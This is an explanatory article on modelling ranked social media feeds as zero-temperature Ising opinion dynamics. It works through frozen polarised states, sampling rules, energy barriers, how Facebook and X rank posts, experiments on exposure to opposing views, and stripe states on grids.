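# Feed ranking as zero-temperature opinion dynamics: which changes freeze polarised communities and which release them

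## What does it mean for opinions to freeze, and what does a ranked feed do?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's beliefs and public opinion change as people influence one another. Physicists approached it with the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz formulated in 1920 to explain how a magnet orders itself. Each atom in the model has a "spin" that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. By the early 1970s Wolfgang Weidlich had drawn the analogy between spins and opinions, as Mullick and Sen (2025) recount in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*. Populations in models based on this analogy tend towards agreement, but sometimes they get stuck in two opposed camps where nobody can change their opinion. Ranked social media feeds can affect this outcome because they select the posts a user sees, and therefore the opinions that can influence that user.

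### Two opinions and one rule

Each user i in the model holds an opinion s_i, which is either +1 or −1, and links between users record who sees whom. Two values suit a referendum or a two-candidate election, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) note in *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field. The two opinions may be on equal terms, or one may have an advantage, as the status quo often does. A tilt is a constant push towards one opinion, which physicists call an external field.

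A single number, the energy, summarises how much disagreement the network contains:

E = −Σ s_i s_j, summed over all linked pairs.

Each linked pair adds −1 to E if it agrees and +1 if it disagrees, so E is the number of disagreeing links minus the number of agreeing ones. Mullick and Sen acknowledge that E has no physical counterpart in a society. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) multiplies E by ½, which doesn't affect comparisons between values.

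Suppose that a of a user's neighbours agree with her and d disagree. If she switches, the agreeing links become disagreeing ones and vice versa, so the energy changes by ΔE = 2(a − d). Under the zero-temperature majority rule, a randomly chosen user switches if that would lower E, keeps her opinion if switching would raise E, and switches with probability 1/2 if E would stay the same. She therefore adopts the majority opinion among all her neighbours and chooses at random on a tie. Physicists call this zero-temperature Glauber dynamics, after Roy Glauber, who introduced the general version in 1963. Conventions for ties differ. In *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*, a tied user always switches, while in other models she keeps her opinion.

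"Zero temperature" means the absence of noise, where noise is the chance that a user changes opinion independently of what the feed shows. Noise includes changes of mind that come from conversations at work or have no identifiable cause. In Glauber's full rule, a user switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(ΔE/T)), where T is the temperature. If three of a user's neighbours agree with her and one does not, ΔE = 4. She abandons the majority 27% of the time at T = 4, about 2% of the time at T = 1, and never at T = 0. At very high temperatures, her neighbours have little influence and each update is close to a coin toss.

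A quench starts from random opinions, as if the temperature had been infinite, and then removes all the noise at once. *Fate of Zero-Temperature Ising Ferromagnets* (Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner) starts with each opinion equally likely. *Zero-temperature Glauber dynamics on Z^d* (Morris, 2008) allows an unequal start, as if a tilt had favoured one opinion beforehand and then vanished along with the noise. A quench greatly simplifies social life, since no population starts without any structure in its views. It is useful because any order or deadlock that appears afterwards must come from the network and the rule.

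Without a tilt, switching every opinion to its opposite leaves E unchanged, so the rule gives neither side an advantage. A population that becomes unanimous must still settle on one of the two opinions, which is called symmetry breaking. The random start and the order of updates determine which opinion it settles on.

### How many neighbours count

The majority rule assumes that a user weighs the opinions of everyone she is linked to. The voter rule is the opposite extreme, where she copies one neighbour chosen at random. The best-of-k rule lies between the two. She samples k posts or neighbours and adopts the majority opinion in the sample. Larger samples make her more likely to adopt the opinion most of her neighbours hold. If 70% of a large neighbourhood holds +1, she holds +1 after an update with probability 0.70 under the voter rule, 0.78 under best-of-3, 0.84 under best-of-5 and 1 under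 the majority rule.

Under the voter rule, either of two linked users who disagree can copy the other, so a connected network freezes only in one of the two unanimous states. A finite population eventually reaches one of them, though Mullick and Sen point out that it may stay mixed for a long time. Under the majority rule, a single link between users who disagree may not change either user's opinion, so the network can freeze while they still disagree.

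### A frozen state with eight users

Suppose users 1 to 4 are all linked to one another and hold +1, while users 5 to 8 are all linked to one another and hold −1. One more link joins user 4 to user 5. Of the network's 13 links, 12 join users who agree and one joins users who disagree, so E = −12 + 1 = −11. If all eight users agreed, E would be −13.

| User | Neighbours who agree | Neighbours who disagree | ΔE if the user switches |
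|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | +6 |
| 4 | 3 (users 1, 2, 3) | 1 (user 5) | +4 |
| 5 | 3 (users 6, 7, 8) | 1 (user 4) | +4 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 3 | 0 | +6 |

Every switch would raise the energy, so no one switches under the majority rule. The state is frozen, although a state of lower energy exists. By the same reasoning, Spirin and colleagues explain that on a honeycomb grid, where everyone has three neighbours, a connected cluster surrounded by opponents survives if each member has at least two allies. In general, a state is frozen if every user has more links to her own camp than to the other.

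The same eight people are not frozen under the voter rule, because when it picks user 4, she copies user 5 with probability 1/4. Under best-of-3, she switches with probability 10/64, or about 16%, if the three posts are independent draws and one author may supply several. If the posts must come from three different people, user 5 can supply only one of them, and user 4 cannot switch. So a small change in how posts are sampled can decide whether a split is permanent.

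A little noise also lets the population leave this state. Suppose user 4 switches against the majority of her neighbours, which raises the energy by 4. User 1 then has two neighbours on her old side and one on the new, so her switch raises it by another 2. Users 2 and 3 can then switch without raising it further, because each now has a majority of neighbours at −1. The total increase needed to leave the state, 4 + 2 = 6, is called the energy barrier. At low temperature the typical wait grows roughly as e^(6/T), a factor of about 400 at T = 1 and about 160,000 at T = 0.5.

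A state is frozen if the rule permits no further change. It is metastable if the population can leave it, but only after a very long time, and stable if it has the lowest possible energy. The eight-user split is frozen without noise and metastable with a little noise, while unanimity is stable in both cases. Usage varies between papers. Spirin and colleagues use "metastable" for states that last forever at zero temperature, and Baek, Ha and Jeong (2011) call such states "absorbing" in *Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks*.

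Some populations never come to rest and never agree. If a ninth user is linked only to users 1 and 8, her neighbours always tie, so under the coin rule she changes sides forever while the two groups stay as they were. Spirin and colleagues call such sites "blinkers" and find them in three-dimensional grids. If tied users keep their opinions instead, the whole nine-user network is frozen. The two outcomes are practically the same for polarisation, so it makes sense to ask whether the split persists as well as whether all movement has stopped.

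Larger models replace the two groups of four with a two-community network, also called a stochastic block model. Each pair of users inside a community is linked with probability p, and each pair across communities with a lower probability q. The cross-exposure ratio is r = q/p. If the communities are the same size, everyone posts equally and the feed shows everything, a fraction r/(1 + r) of the posts a user sees comes from the other community. For example, in two communities of 1,000 people with p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, a typical user has about 50 links inside her community and 10 across, so r = 0.2 and one post in six comes from the other community. In the split state, each community is unanimous or nearly so, and the two hold opposite opinions.

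### What a ranked feed does

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a documentation page last updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook selects and ranks posts from the friends, Pages and groups that a user follows. The system first gathers the available posts and leaves out those flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. A lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts. Further models predict how the user would react to each one, such as by scrolling past it or following a link out of Facebook. The system combines these predictions into a relevance score, sorts the posts from highest to lowest, and adjusts the mix to avoid showing several videos in a row.

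Her reactions then affect how the feed ranks posts for her next time. Meta lists as one input how often she has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the previous seven days. Clicking "Show less" temporarily lowers the score of a post and of others like it. X, formerly Twitter, also uses reactions to train the ranking model itself, a neural network that is "continuously trained on your interactions", according to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*.

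The score itself is usually simple arithmetic. On most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will click, comment, share and so on, according to Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The notes to the code that X released in May 2026 give the formula as the sum of weight × P(action) over such actions, fifteen of which they list. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. (X published code again in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*, so details may have moved since.)

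The formula can rank a provocative post above one that more people would like. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.21. A more provocative post, with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, scores 0.25 and goes first. Agreement is not among the fifteen actions on X's list, and a furious reply counts as a reply just as a friendly one does. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Ranking by engagement may therefore fill a feed with like-minded posts, or it may bring in opponents' most irritating ones.

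Ranked feeds also show posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Facebook adds suggested public posts, which a separate system selects by predicted interest or engagement, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. X ranks posts from followed accounts and other accounts together. The platform therefore partly determines who influences whom. Both companies also offer a feed of posts from followed accounts only, newest first, which researchers can compare with the ranked feed.

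### Three things called polarisation

Castellano and colleagues warn that physicists have used the word "polarisation" with opposite meanings. The confusion may come from magnets, since a magnet is fully polarised when all its spins point the same way, which in a population would be consensus. Outside physics, the word covers at least three different conditions.

Segregated exposure is about who sees whom. In the model it depends on the links and on what the feed shows, and r/(1 + r) measures it. Disagreement on issues is about what people think, which the model represents as a pattern of +1s and −1s. Either can occur without the other. If all eight users in the example held +1, their exposure would be as segregated as before, but they wouldn't disagree. In a thoroughly mixed network with evenly divided opinions, disagreement is at its greatest and there is no segregation.

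Affective polarisation is dislike of political opponents. Researchers measure it with surveys, often by asking people to rate the other party on a scale from cold to warm. The two-opinion model has no variable for this dislike, which can grow even when people's views on policy stay the same.

The model is thin even as an account of disagreement. It has one issue, no moderates and no strength of conviction, whereas Starnini and colleagues list richer formats, from five-point survey scales to positions on many issues at once. Castellano and colleagues concede that the charge of oversimplification is usually well grounded, but reply that large-scale behaviour often depends only on general features such as symmetry, and hardly at all on the details of individual conduct. That defence is weaker for freezing than for most questions, because the outcome in the eight-user network depended on whether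 three posts could share an author. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for the field, argues more modestly that such models are valuable for isolating mechanisms, and calls for studies of polarisation to measure opinion, identity, network structure and exposure together. By that standard, a frozen split in the model is a hypothesis about exposure and stated opinion, so a survey of whether people feel warmer towards their opponents after a change of feed can neither confirm nor refute it.

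## How does a feed translate into an opinion model, and do people behave that way?

The feed settings a platform controls have counterparts in the opinion model, so we can represent a change to the feed as a change to the model and calculate its effect. The calculation is useful only if people respond to posts roughly as the model's users do. Most experiments suggest that people who see an opposing view usually keep their opinion, and that those who change it move towards the opposing view more often than away from it. The exceptions determine whether showing people the other side weakens a split or strengthens it.

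### The correspondence

| On the platform | In the model |
|---|---|
| Accounts a user follows, and other accounts whose posts are candidates for her feed | Her neighbours |
| Ranking weights | The probability that she samples a given neighbour's post |
| The number of posts that shape one judgement | k in the best-of-k rule |
| Follow suggestions | Changes of links |
| Log-in times | The update clock, meaning who updates when |
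| Extra reach for one political side | Tilt |

The second row needs explaining because a feed sorts posts, while the best-of-k rule draws them at random. Users rarely read the whole feed and are more likely to see posts near the top, so each position corresponds to a probability of being seen. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) uses a softmax-type rule for this step. In its standard form, the chance that a post with score v appears is proportional to e^(αv), where α sets how strongly the system favours high scores. For the two posts that scored 0.21 and 0.25 in the earlier ranking example, the chances are almost equal at α = 1, but at α = 50 the more provocative post appears 88% of the time.

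The value of k is harder to determine because the platform can count the posts a user scrolls past but not the ones that shape her opinion. She may scroll past 200 posts in an evening and form her view of a strike from three of them.

Users cut links as well as adding them through follow suggestions. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* attributes political sorting on Twitter to people who block accounts from the other side. A model in which links change only through follow suggestions would miss some of the separation.

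In a 2019 model by Perra and Rocha, which Davidson and Ye describe, users read a list of opinions sorted by an algorithm. When the two opinions were equally common, all but one of the sorting schemes left the balance unchanged. When the algorithm introduced tilt by inserting posts with a particular stance, opinions quickly moved towards that stance. A ranking formula can also produce tilt by accident, for example if one side's posts attract more replies.

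### One user with ten neighbours

Suppose a user holds −1, and of her ten neighbours six hold +1 and four hold −1. If each neighbour contributes one post and the feed treats them equally, a randomly chosen post supports +1 with probability p = 0.6. Under the voter rule she copies one post, so she switches with probability 0.60. Under best-of-three she switches if two or three of the posts support +1, which has probability

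3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648.

Under the full majority rule she counts all ten and switches with certainty. (If the three posts must come from three different people, the middle figure rises slightly, to 0.667.)

Ranking changes p. The table shows three cases. Its last column applies if a user who follows the majority rule weights each post as the feed does.

| What the feed shows | p | Voter rule | Best-of-three | Majority rule |
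|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten neighbours equally | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Posts that agree with her at double weight | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Posts that disagree with her at double weight | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1 |

Doubling the weight of agreeable posts lowers a user's chance of switching by 17 percentage points under the voter rule and by about 25 under best-of-three. Under the majority rule, it reverses the outcome. The more posts a user weighs, the more sharply she responds when a change in ranking moves p across one half. If she counted people and ignored how prominently the feed displayed them, every entry in the last column would be 1, and ranking would have no effect unless it hid someone completely.

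### Influence that runs one way

The energy E assumes that influence is mutual. Mullick and Sen write this as J_ij = J_ji, where J is the strength of the influence between two people. Feeds often violate this condition. A creator with a million followers affects many people whose posts she never sees. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the bond that followers form with creators as enduring but unreciprocated.

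Without mutual influence, a switch can increase total disagreement. Suppose a creator who holds +1 follows two accounts that hold −1, and has five followers who hold +1. Under the majority rule she switches to −1, because she sees only the two accounts she follows. Her switch removes two disagreements and creates five. If the links were mutual, she would also see her five followers, and she would keep +1 because they outnumber the two accounts.

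Disagreement can even circulate indefinitely. Suppose A follows only B, B follows only C, and C follows only A. At first, only A holds +1. If they log in repeatedly in the order C, A, B, each copying the account they follow, all three hold their original opinions again after two rounds. Mutual links rule out such a cycle because every switch towards a strict majority lowers E, which cannot fall forever.

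Some results hold without an energy function. A state is still frozen if every user sees more of her own camp than of the other, regardless of who sees her posts. The system also still freezes eventually if the ranking stays fixed, tied users keep their opinions and the order of log-ins is random. To see why, start from any state and let only users who would switch to +1 update, until none remain. Then let only users who would switch to −1 update, again until none remain. Each switch to −1 makes +1 less common in other people's feeds, so no user at −1 gains a reason to switch to +1, and the sequence ends in a frozen state. A random order of log-ins will eventually contain such a sequence. The frozen state may be unanimous or split.

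The energy barrier disappears, and the waiting times calculated from it no longer apply. The voter rule also loses its most convenient properties. Mullick and Sen explain that on a grid with mutual links, an opinion that starts with a share x of the population wins with probability x. But if 99 people follow one creator who follows nobody, the creator's opinion always wins, even if all 99 started with the opposite opinion. Two such creators with opposite opinions can keep a population divided forever, even though no one considers more than one post at a time.

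The Ising model is also unusual in that a person's opinion does not grow stronger as it comes back to her through the people she has influenced. Baravi, Feinerman and Raz (2022), in *Echo chambers in the Ising model and implications on the mean magnetization*, attribute this to a special symmetry. Models without any such symmetry generally do produce this echo, so calculations borrowed from the Ising model may underestimate how much a feed reinforces what a user already thinks.

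### Posts, silent users and private convictions

The model treats every opinion as visible, but users on a real platform see posts, and a small minority of accounts writes most of them. Suppose the four neighbours who hold −1 in the ten-neighbour example post daily and the six who hold +1 post weekly. In a week the feed receives 28 posts for −1 and six for +1, so p falls from 0.60 to 0.18. Under best-of-three, the user's chance of switching falls from 65% to 8%, although most of her neighbours disagree with her.

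Reactions are also a poor guide to opinions. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) showed about a million Facebook users advertisements for a racial justice organisation, randomly assigning them to see no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Opposing comments increased later reactions, comments and shares by 43%, from a base of only 0.02% of users. Nearly all of the extra activity supported the original post, so the increase did not mean that users liked the opposing comments.

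Many people also have convictions that do not come from their feed. Romero (2026), in *Conviction versus Conformity in a Random-Field Ising Electorate*, represents these as a personal tilt, h_i, that competes with a voter's social ties. At zero temperature the voter adopts the sign of

r h_i + Σ J_ij s_j,

where r here sets the strength of conviction relative to social influence (it is not the cross-exposure ratio). Romero derives the convictions from surveys of American voters. Their size is about 1.7 for strong partisans and 1.1 for weak ones, while 24% of voters have little or none. An online friend exerts a pull of 0.25.

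With r = 1 and no other ties, a weak partisan changes sides only if the online friends who oppose her outnumber those who support her by at least five. For a strong partisan, the threshold is seven. In the ten-neighbour example the difference is two, so both partisans would keep their opinions, while an independent would adopt the majority view. These thresholds are only indicative, because Romero chose the tie strengths for illustration.

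More ties make convictions less decisive. When 5% of ties are antagonistic (pushing people towards disagreement), the strength of conviction needed to balance social influence grows almost in proportion to the number of ties. When half are antagonistic, it grows only roughly as the square root of that number. However, Romero's calculations describe the lowest-energy state, and a population may get stuck long before reaching it.

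Conviction can produce a split that looks just like a frozen one. If everyone in one community privately favours +1 and everyone in the other favours −1, the two communities will stay opposed even if the feed mixes their posts evenly. Changing the ranking could release a split that depends on exposure but would have little effect on this kind. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers need evidence about individuals as well as a map of who agrees with whom.

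### Do people copy one source or wait for several?

In research on how behaviour spreads, the voter rule corresponds to simple contagion, where one exposure can be enough, as with gossip or a disease. The majority rule corresponds to complex contagion, where a person needs independent reinforcement from several others, especially if the behaviour is costly or risky. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) explains that a simple contagion can cross between communities on a single long-range link, whereas a complex one needs a wide bridge of many links.

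Researchers can test for reinforcement by checking whether several exposures together have more effect than they would if each acted independently. If one source persuades a person 10% of the time, two sources acting independently should succeed 19% of the time. A higher rate suggests complex contagion. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) reports a country-scale randomised experiment in which exposure to several active peers raised adoption above the level expected from independent exposures. In an earlier experiment by Damon Centola, people were more likely to adopt a health-related behaviour when more of their neighbours had done so.

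How many sources people need before they adopt something appears to depend on the content. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* summarises research in which political hashtags needed reinforcement from several sources, while more ordinary content often spread after a single exposure. Starnini and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment in which automated Twitter accounts controlled how many sources of a hashtag each user saw. A threshold explained adoption better than independent exposures did. Best-of-k with k above one therefore looks more plausible than the voter rule for political content.

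An important weakness of this evidence is that a person doesn't have to give anything up to use a hashtag for the first time, whereas the model's user abandons one opinion for its opposite. *Social Physics* adds that simple and complex contagion can happen at the same time, and that telling them apart requires suitable data and models.

Experiments on conformity come closer to the model, because they often involve people who already have an opinion. Psychologists describe the results with F(y) ~ y^a, where y is the share of others who hold the opposing view and F is the rate at which a person adopts it. The voter rule is the case a = 1. Starnini and colleagues report evidence for values of a below one, which give minorities relatively strong influence, and for values above one, which weaken it. One set of data suggested conformity but was hard to distinguish from a straight line. If F is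 a probability, a user who faces 60% opposition switches with probability 0.77 at a = 0.5 and 0.22 at a = 3. The a = 3 case describes a user who samples three posts and switches only when all three oppose her.

Unanimity may matter more than the best-of-k rule allows. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the early 1950s, a single dissenter drastically reduced the majority's influence. If the same holds for feeds, one sympathetic post among several hostile ones could be enough to keep a user from changing her opinion, and best-of-three would then overstate how readily people switch.

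### What people do when they see opposing views

Under all of these rules, a user who responds to a post moves towards the opinion in it (attraction). Real users might instead move away, which researchers call repulsion or a backfire effect.

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) found some evidence of this in a Twitter experiment from late 2017. The researchers recruited Americans who identified with a party and used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Participants answered ten policy questions before and after, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale.

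Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative relative to those who did not. The estimate was 0.60 points for the 53 who correctly answered every question about the account's tweets. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism or rule out that the shift came from seeing more about politics in general rather than from the opposing views. The messages also came from elites, who are more polarised than the public, so the result may not generalise to posts by ordinary users.

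In experiments that showed people one other person's opinion, they mostly moved towards it. For *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016), Takács, Flache and Mäs asked students in the Netherlands to rate their opinions from 0 to 100 and then showed them someone else's rating. In the first study, with 89 students and 617 exchanges, students moved further towards the other person the more they had disagreed. The fitted curve implies a shift of about 10 points for a gap of 50 points.

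In the second study, with 100 students and 850 exchanges, the researchers also tried to make participants dislike each other, for example by telling them when their partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them an insulting message. In the control condition, 35% moved towards their partner on first seeing the partner's opinion, 58% did not move and 7% moved away. In the disliking condition, the figures were 33%, 58% and 9%. But the manipulation was weak, as the average rating of the partner fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100. The researchers also deliberately avoided mentioning groups, so the study cannot show how people react to a party they have disliked for years.

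Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, came closer to a real feed. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 Dutch users with an interest in politics, and showed them posts about development aid and tax deals with multinationals. They described the response with the equation

change in opinion = αd(1 − γd),

where d is the distance to the opinion in the post on a scale from 0 to 1, α is persuasiveness (not the softmax parameter) and γ measures how quickly distance weakens influence. If γ is greater than 1, influence changes sign at d = 1/γ. The estimates put α at about 0.2 and the change of sign at about 80% of the scale. People therefore moved towards most posts, and possibly away from very distant ones, but the evidence for repulsion was weak.

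The wording of the post also mattered at first. Arguments that appealed to readers' own moral values moved their opinions toward the post's position even when it was far from their own, while arguments based on the other side's values could move them away from it. A week later this difference had faded, although the overall influence of the posts had, if anything, grown. In a second study of 272 people, which used statements written by other participants, opinions changed no more than in a control group that saw no argument. Ordinary posts may be less persuasive than texts written by researchers.

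More recent experiments also tend to find attraction. Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Those who earned money by answering quizzes about the creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of a group that followed non-political creators, with signs of larger effects among viewers who initially disagreed. Part of that gap came from the comparison group moving to the right. But participants' donations also shifted about 10 percentage points towards liberal causes, and the shift held in comparison with a group that received no encouragement.

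In a survey experiment that accompanied their Facebook study, Donati and Song found that opposing comments moved readers towards the commenters' position and reduced donations to the racial justice organisation by 7.2%. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. That study had only 83 participants, and a conversation is a much stronger influence than a post in a feed.

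Feelings about opponents may change differently from opinions. The comments that moved opinions in Donati and Song's survey also made Democrats angrier than Republicans. But exposure to the other side can also improve feelings. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets and found that the news in their feeds substantially affected which news sites they visited. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports a two-month experiment of this kind in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation. Starnini and colleagues describe a British experiment with online discussions about immigration, in which affective polarisation rose in like-minded groups and fell in mixed ones.

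The small size of these effects is a problem for the model, which treats every change of opinion as a complete switch. Suppose a community's opinions follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation to one side of neutral. Shifting the curve 0.1 standard deviations towards the other side would move only about 2.5% of members past neutral. Months of exposure to selected creators would therefore have far less effect than a single update in the ten-neighbour example.

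People keeping their opinions does not necessarily invalidate the model, because they may do so out of inattention or conviction. Inattention only slows the process. If every user skips nine updates in ten at random, the population takes ten times as long to freeze but freezes in the same states with the same probabilities. Conviction changes the states themselves, since a user who permanently resists the majority can maintain a split or prevent one. An experiment that records only that 58% of people did not change their opinions cannot distinguish inattention from conviction.

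### Why the sign of influence matters most

The value of k and the strength of conviction affect how easily a split dissolves, but the sign of influence determines whether contact with the other side helps dissolve it at all. In the eight-user network, the split had energy −11 and unanimity −13 because the link between users 4 and 5 attracted. If that link repels, users 4 and 5 prefer to disagree with each other. The two energies then swap, making the split the stable state.

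The energy barrier also rises, from 6 to 8, and the path out of the split with the lowest barrier is now for users 1, 2 and 3 to switch before user 4. At a temperature of 1, the higher barrier makes the typical wait to leave the split about seven times as long. Each further repelling link between the groups lowers the energy of the split by 1 and raises that of unanimity by 1, so a platform that added such links to bring people together would strengthen the division.

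Keijzer and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations of 50 users with opinions on a continuous scale. Each user heard only from the people most similar to her, and the researchers varied how many people that included. When users could only attract one another, or when repulsion required extreme disagreement, wider exposure led to consensus. When moderate disagreement was enough to repel people, wider exposure split the population into two opposite camps. When the researchers used the response they had estimated from their first experiment, wider exposure reduced polarisation, because repulsion was too rare to outweigh attraction. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model and warns that an intervention that ignores whether influence attracts or repels can backfire in either direction.

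Present evidence favours assuming attraction, but it is weakest for the people who disagree most, who matter most in a split. Repulsion, if it exists, should appear among them. Estimates from the first Facebook experiment imply that a post from the other side moves its reader about 3 points closer when two communities are at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, but about 2 points away when they are at 5 and 95. The two-opinion model represents both pairs as the same split, with one community at +1 and the other at −1, so researchers need to know how far apart the communities are before they can use it to predict the effect of more cross-exposure.

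## When do opinions freeze on a network without separate communities?

The eight users in the earlier example started in two groups with a single link between them, but opinions can also freeze on a network without communities. If people on such a network start with random opinions, the majority rule can create two large camps and then hold them in place. How often this happens depends on the pattern of links, the number of links per person and how evenly opinions are divided at the start.

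### Stripes on a square grid

Physicists have studied this most thoroughly on a square grid, usually with opposite edges joined so that everyone has four neighbours. In *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets*, Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner randomly assigned each opinion to exactly half the population, then applied the majority rule to one person at a time. They ran the simulation from at least 100,000 starting arrangements for each grid size, up to 512 by 512.

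The population became unanimous in about two-thirds of runs. In the rest, it ended in permanent stripes, bands of +1 and −1 that span the grid. Stripes still formed on larger grids, and the trend pointed to a probability of stripes of about 0.315 on a very large grid. Nearly all striped runs ended with just two stripes. On a 200 by 200 grid, fewer than 0.07% ended with four.

Stripes last because a straight boundary cannot move. A person beside the boundary has three neighbours who share her opinion and one who doesn't, so she keeps it, and so does the person opposite. At a corner, she has two neighbours on each side, and the coin toss for ties can change her opinion. An island of one opinion always has corners, so it can erode until it vanishes, but a horizontal or vertical stripe that crosses the whole grid has none. Diagonal stripes have staircase edges with many corners, so they eventually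 dissolve, though Spirin and colleagues found that this takes much longer than the rest of the process.

Barros, Krapivsky and Redner (2009), in *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets and Crossing Probabilities*, worked out the probability of stripes from the pattern that forms soon after the start. By then, neighbouring patches have merged into larger regions with smooth boundaries. The pattern has the same statistics as a random landscape with one colour above the average height and the other below it, and exact formulas give the probability that a region in such a landscape crosses from one side to the other. After this early stage, the boundaries only straighten and shrink, without changing which regions cross the grid. A region that crosses only from top to bottom must therefore become a vertical stripe, while one that crosses in both directions takes over the whole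 grid.

The formulas give a probability of 0.169 for vertical stripes and the same for horizontal ones, so 0.339 in total. If the grid has real edges, the total is

1/2 − (√3/2π) ln(27/16) ≈ 0.356.

Simulations agreed closely with both figures. After 200 rounds of updates, the pattern of crossings matched the final outcome in more than 99.8% of runs, even though the population took far longer to settle.

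Agreement is much rarer in three dimensions than in two. Spirin and colleagues simulated 27,000 people on a cubic grid, where everyone has six neighbours, and found that only about one run in 1,000 reached unanimity. Each opinion usually formed a single connected body that stretched through the cube in all three directions. On the boundary between opinions, "blinkers", people whose neighbours were evenly split, never stopped switching, so large populations neither agreed nor came to rest.

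### Three rules with the same energy

The energy alone does not determine the stripe probabilities, even though the majority rule never raises it. Godrèche and Pleimling (2018) showed this in *Freezing in stripe states for kinetic Ising models* by comparing the standard rule with two others that count neighbours differently. Under the paired rule, a person switches if her north and east neighbours both oppose her, or if her south and west neighbours both do. Under the one-way rule, she looks only at her north and east neighbours and switches if both oppose her. With some noise, any given pattern of opinions appears equally often under all three rules in the long run. Without noise, opinions freeze differently under the three rules, as the shares from 6.4 million runs show.

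| Rule | Unanimity | Horizontal or vertical stripes | Diagonal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.661 | 0.339 | 0 |
| Paired | 0.630 | 0.332 | 0.038 |
| One-way | 0.631 | 0.332 | 0.038 |

Almost all the difference comes from diagonal stripes that run from south-west to north-east. Someone at a corner on the lower edge of such a stripe has opponents to the south and east and allies to the north and west. Under the standard rule she is tied and may switch, but under the paired rule each pair contains one ally, so she never switches. Diagonal stripes in the other direction still dissolve, because there the two opponents belong to the same pair. The method of Barros and colleagues predicts a share of 0.021 for the diagonal stripes that freeze, just over half the true figure, so it fails once the rule treats some directions differently from others.

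On a platform, the one-way rule is the majority rule for users who each follow two accounts that don't follow them back, and who keep their opinion on a tie. It gives almost the same results as the paired rule, where influence is mutual. In this case, freezing depended on which neighbours had to oppose a person together, and hardly at all on whether she influenced them in return. The effect on unanimity is only three percentage points, but chance error with this many runs is about a hundred times smaller. Two feeds could therefore rank every pattern of disagreement in the same order and still freeze populations at different rates.

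### From grids to irregular networks

The stripes are specific to the grid. A social network has no compass directions or straight lines, so neither the probability of 0.339 nor the method of calculating it applies there. The condition for freezing still applies, because it requires only that everyone has more links to their own camp than to the other.

The grid also makes a split look easier to leave than it would be elsewhere. Suppose a little noise makes one person beside a straight boundary switch, which raises the energy by 4. Her neighbours along the boundary now have equal numbers of neighbours on each side, and the rest of the row can follow without raising the energy further. The energy barrier is therefore 4, however large the grid. *Metastability of the Ising model on random regular graphs at zero temperature* (2014) studies networks that are random except that everyone has the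 same number of links. On these networks, the time needed to leave a metastable state grows exponentially with the number of people.

A few long-range links may preserve local camps rather than break them up, because they can give people allies elsewhere. Boyer and Miramontes (2003), in *Interface motion and pinning in small-world networks*, added random shortcuts to grids and found that opinions froze into a patchwork with no large-scale order. On a grid, a person at the corner of a boundary can have two neighbours who agree with her and two who disagree. If she gains a link to someone distant who agrees with her, she has three allies and two opponents, and the boundary stops moving at that point.

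A random network, which links every pair of people with the same probability, has neither a grid nor communities. *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks* reports that the majority rule still traps some runs on these networks permanently. The trapped populations always consisted of two camps of roughly equal size, with a large share of links running between them, so the cause was not small, tightly knit groups that had formed by chance and broken away from everyone else. Repeated runs on any one network became trapped equally often, so a few unusual networks were not responsible either.

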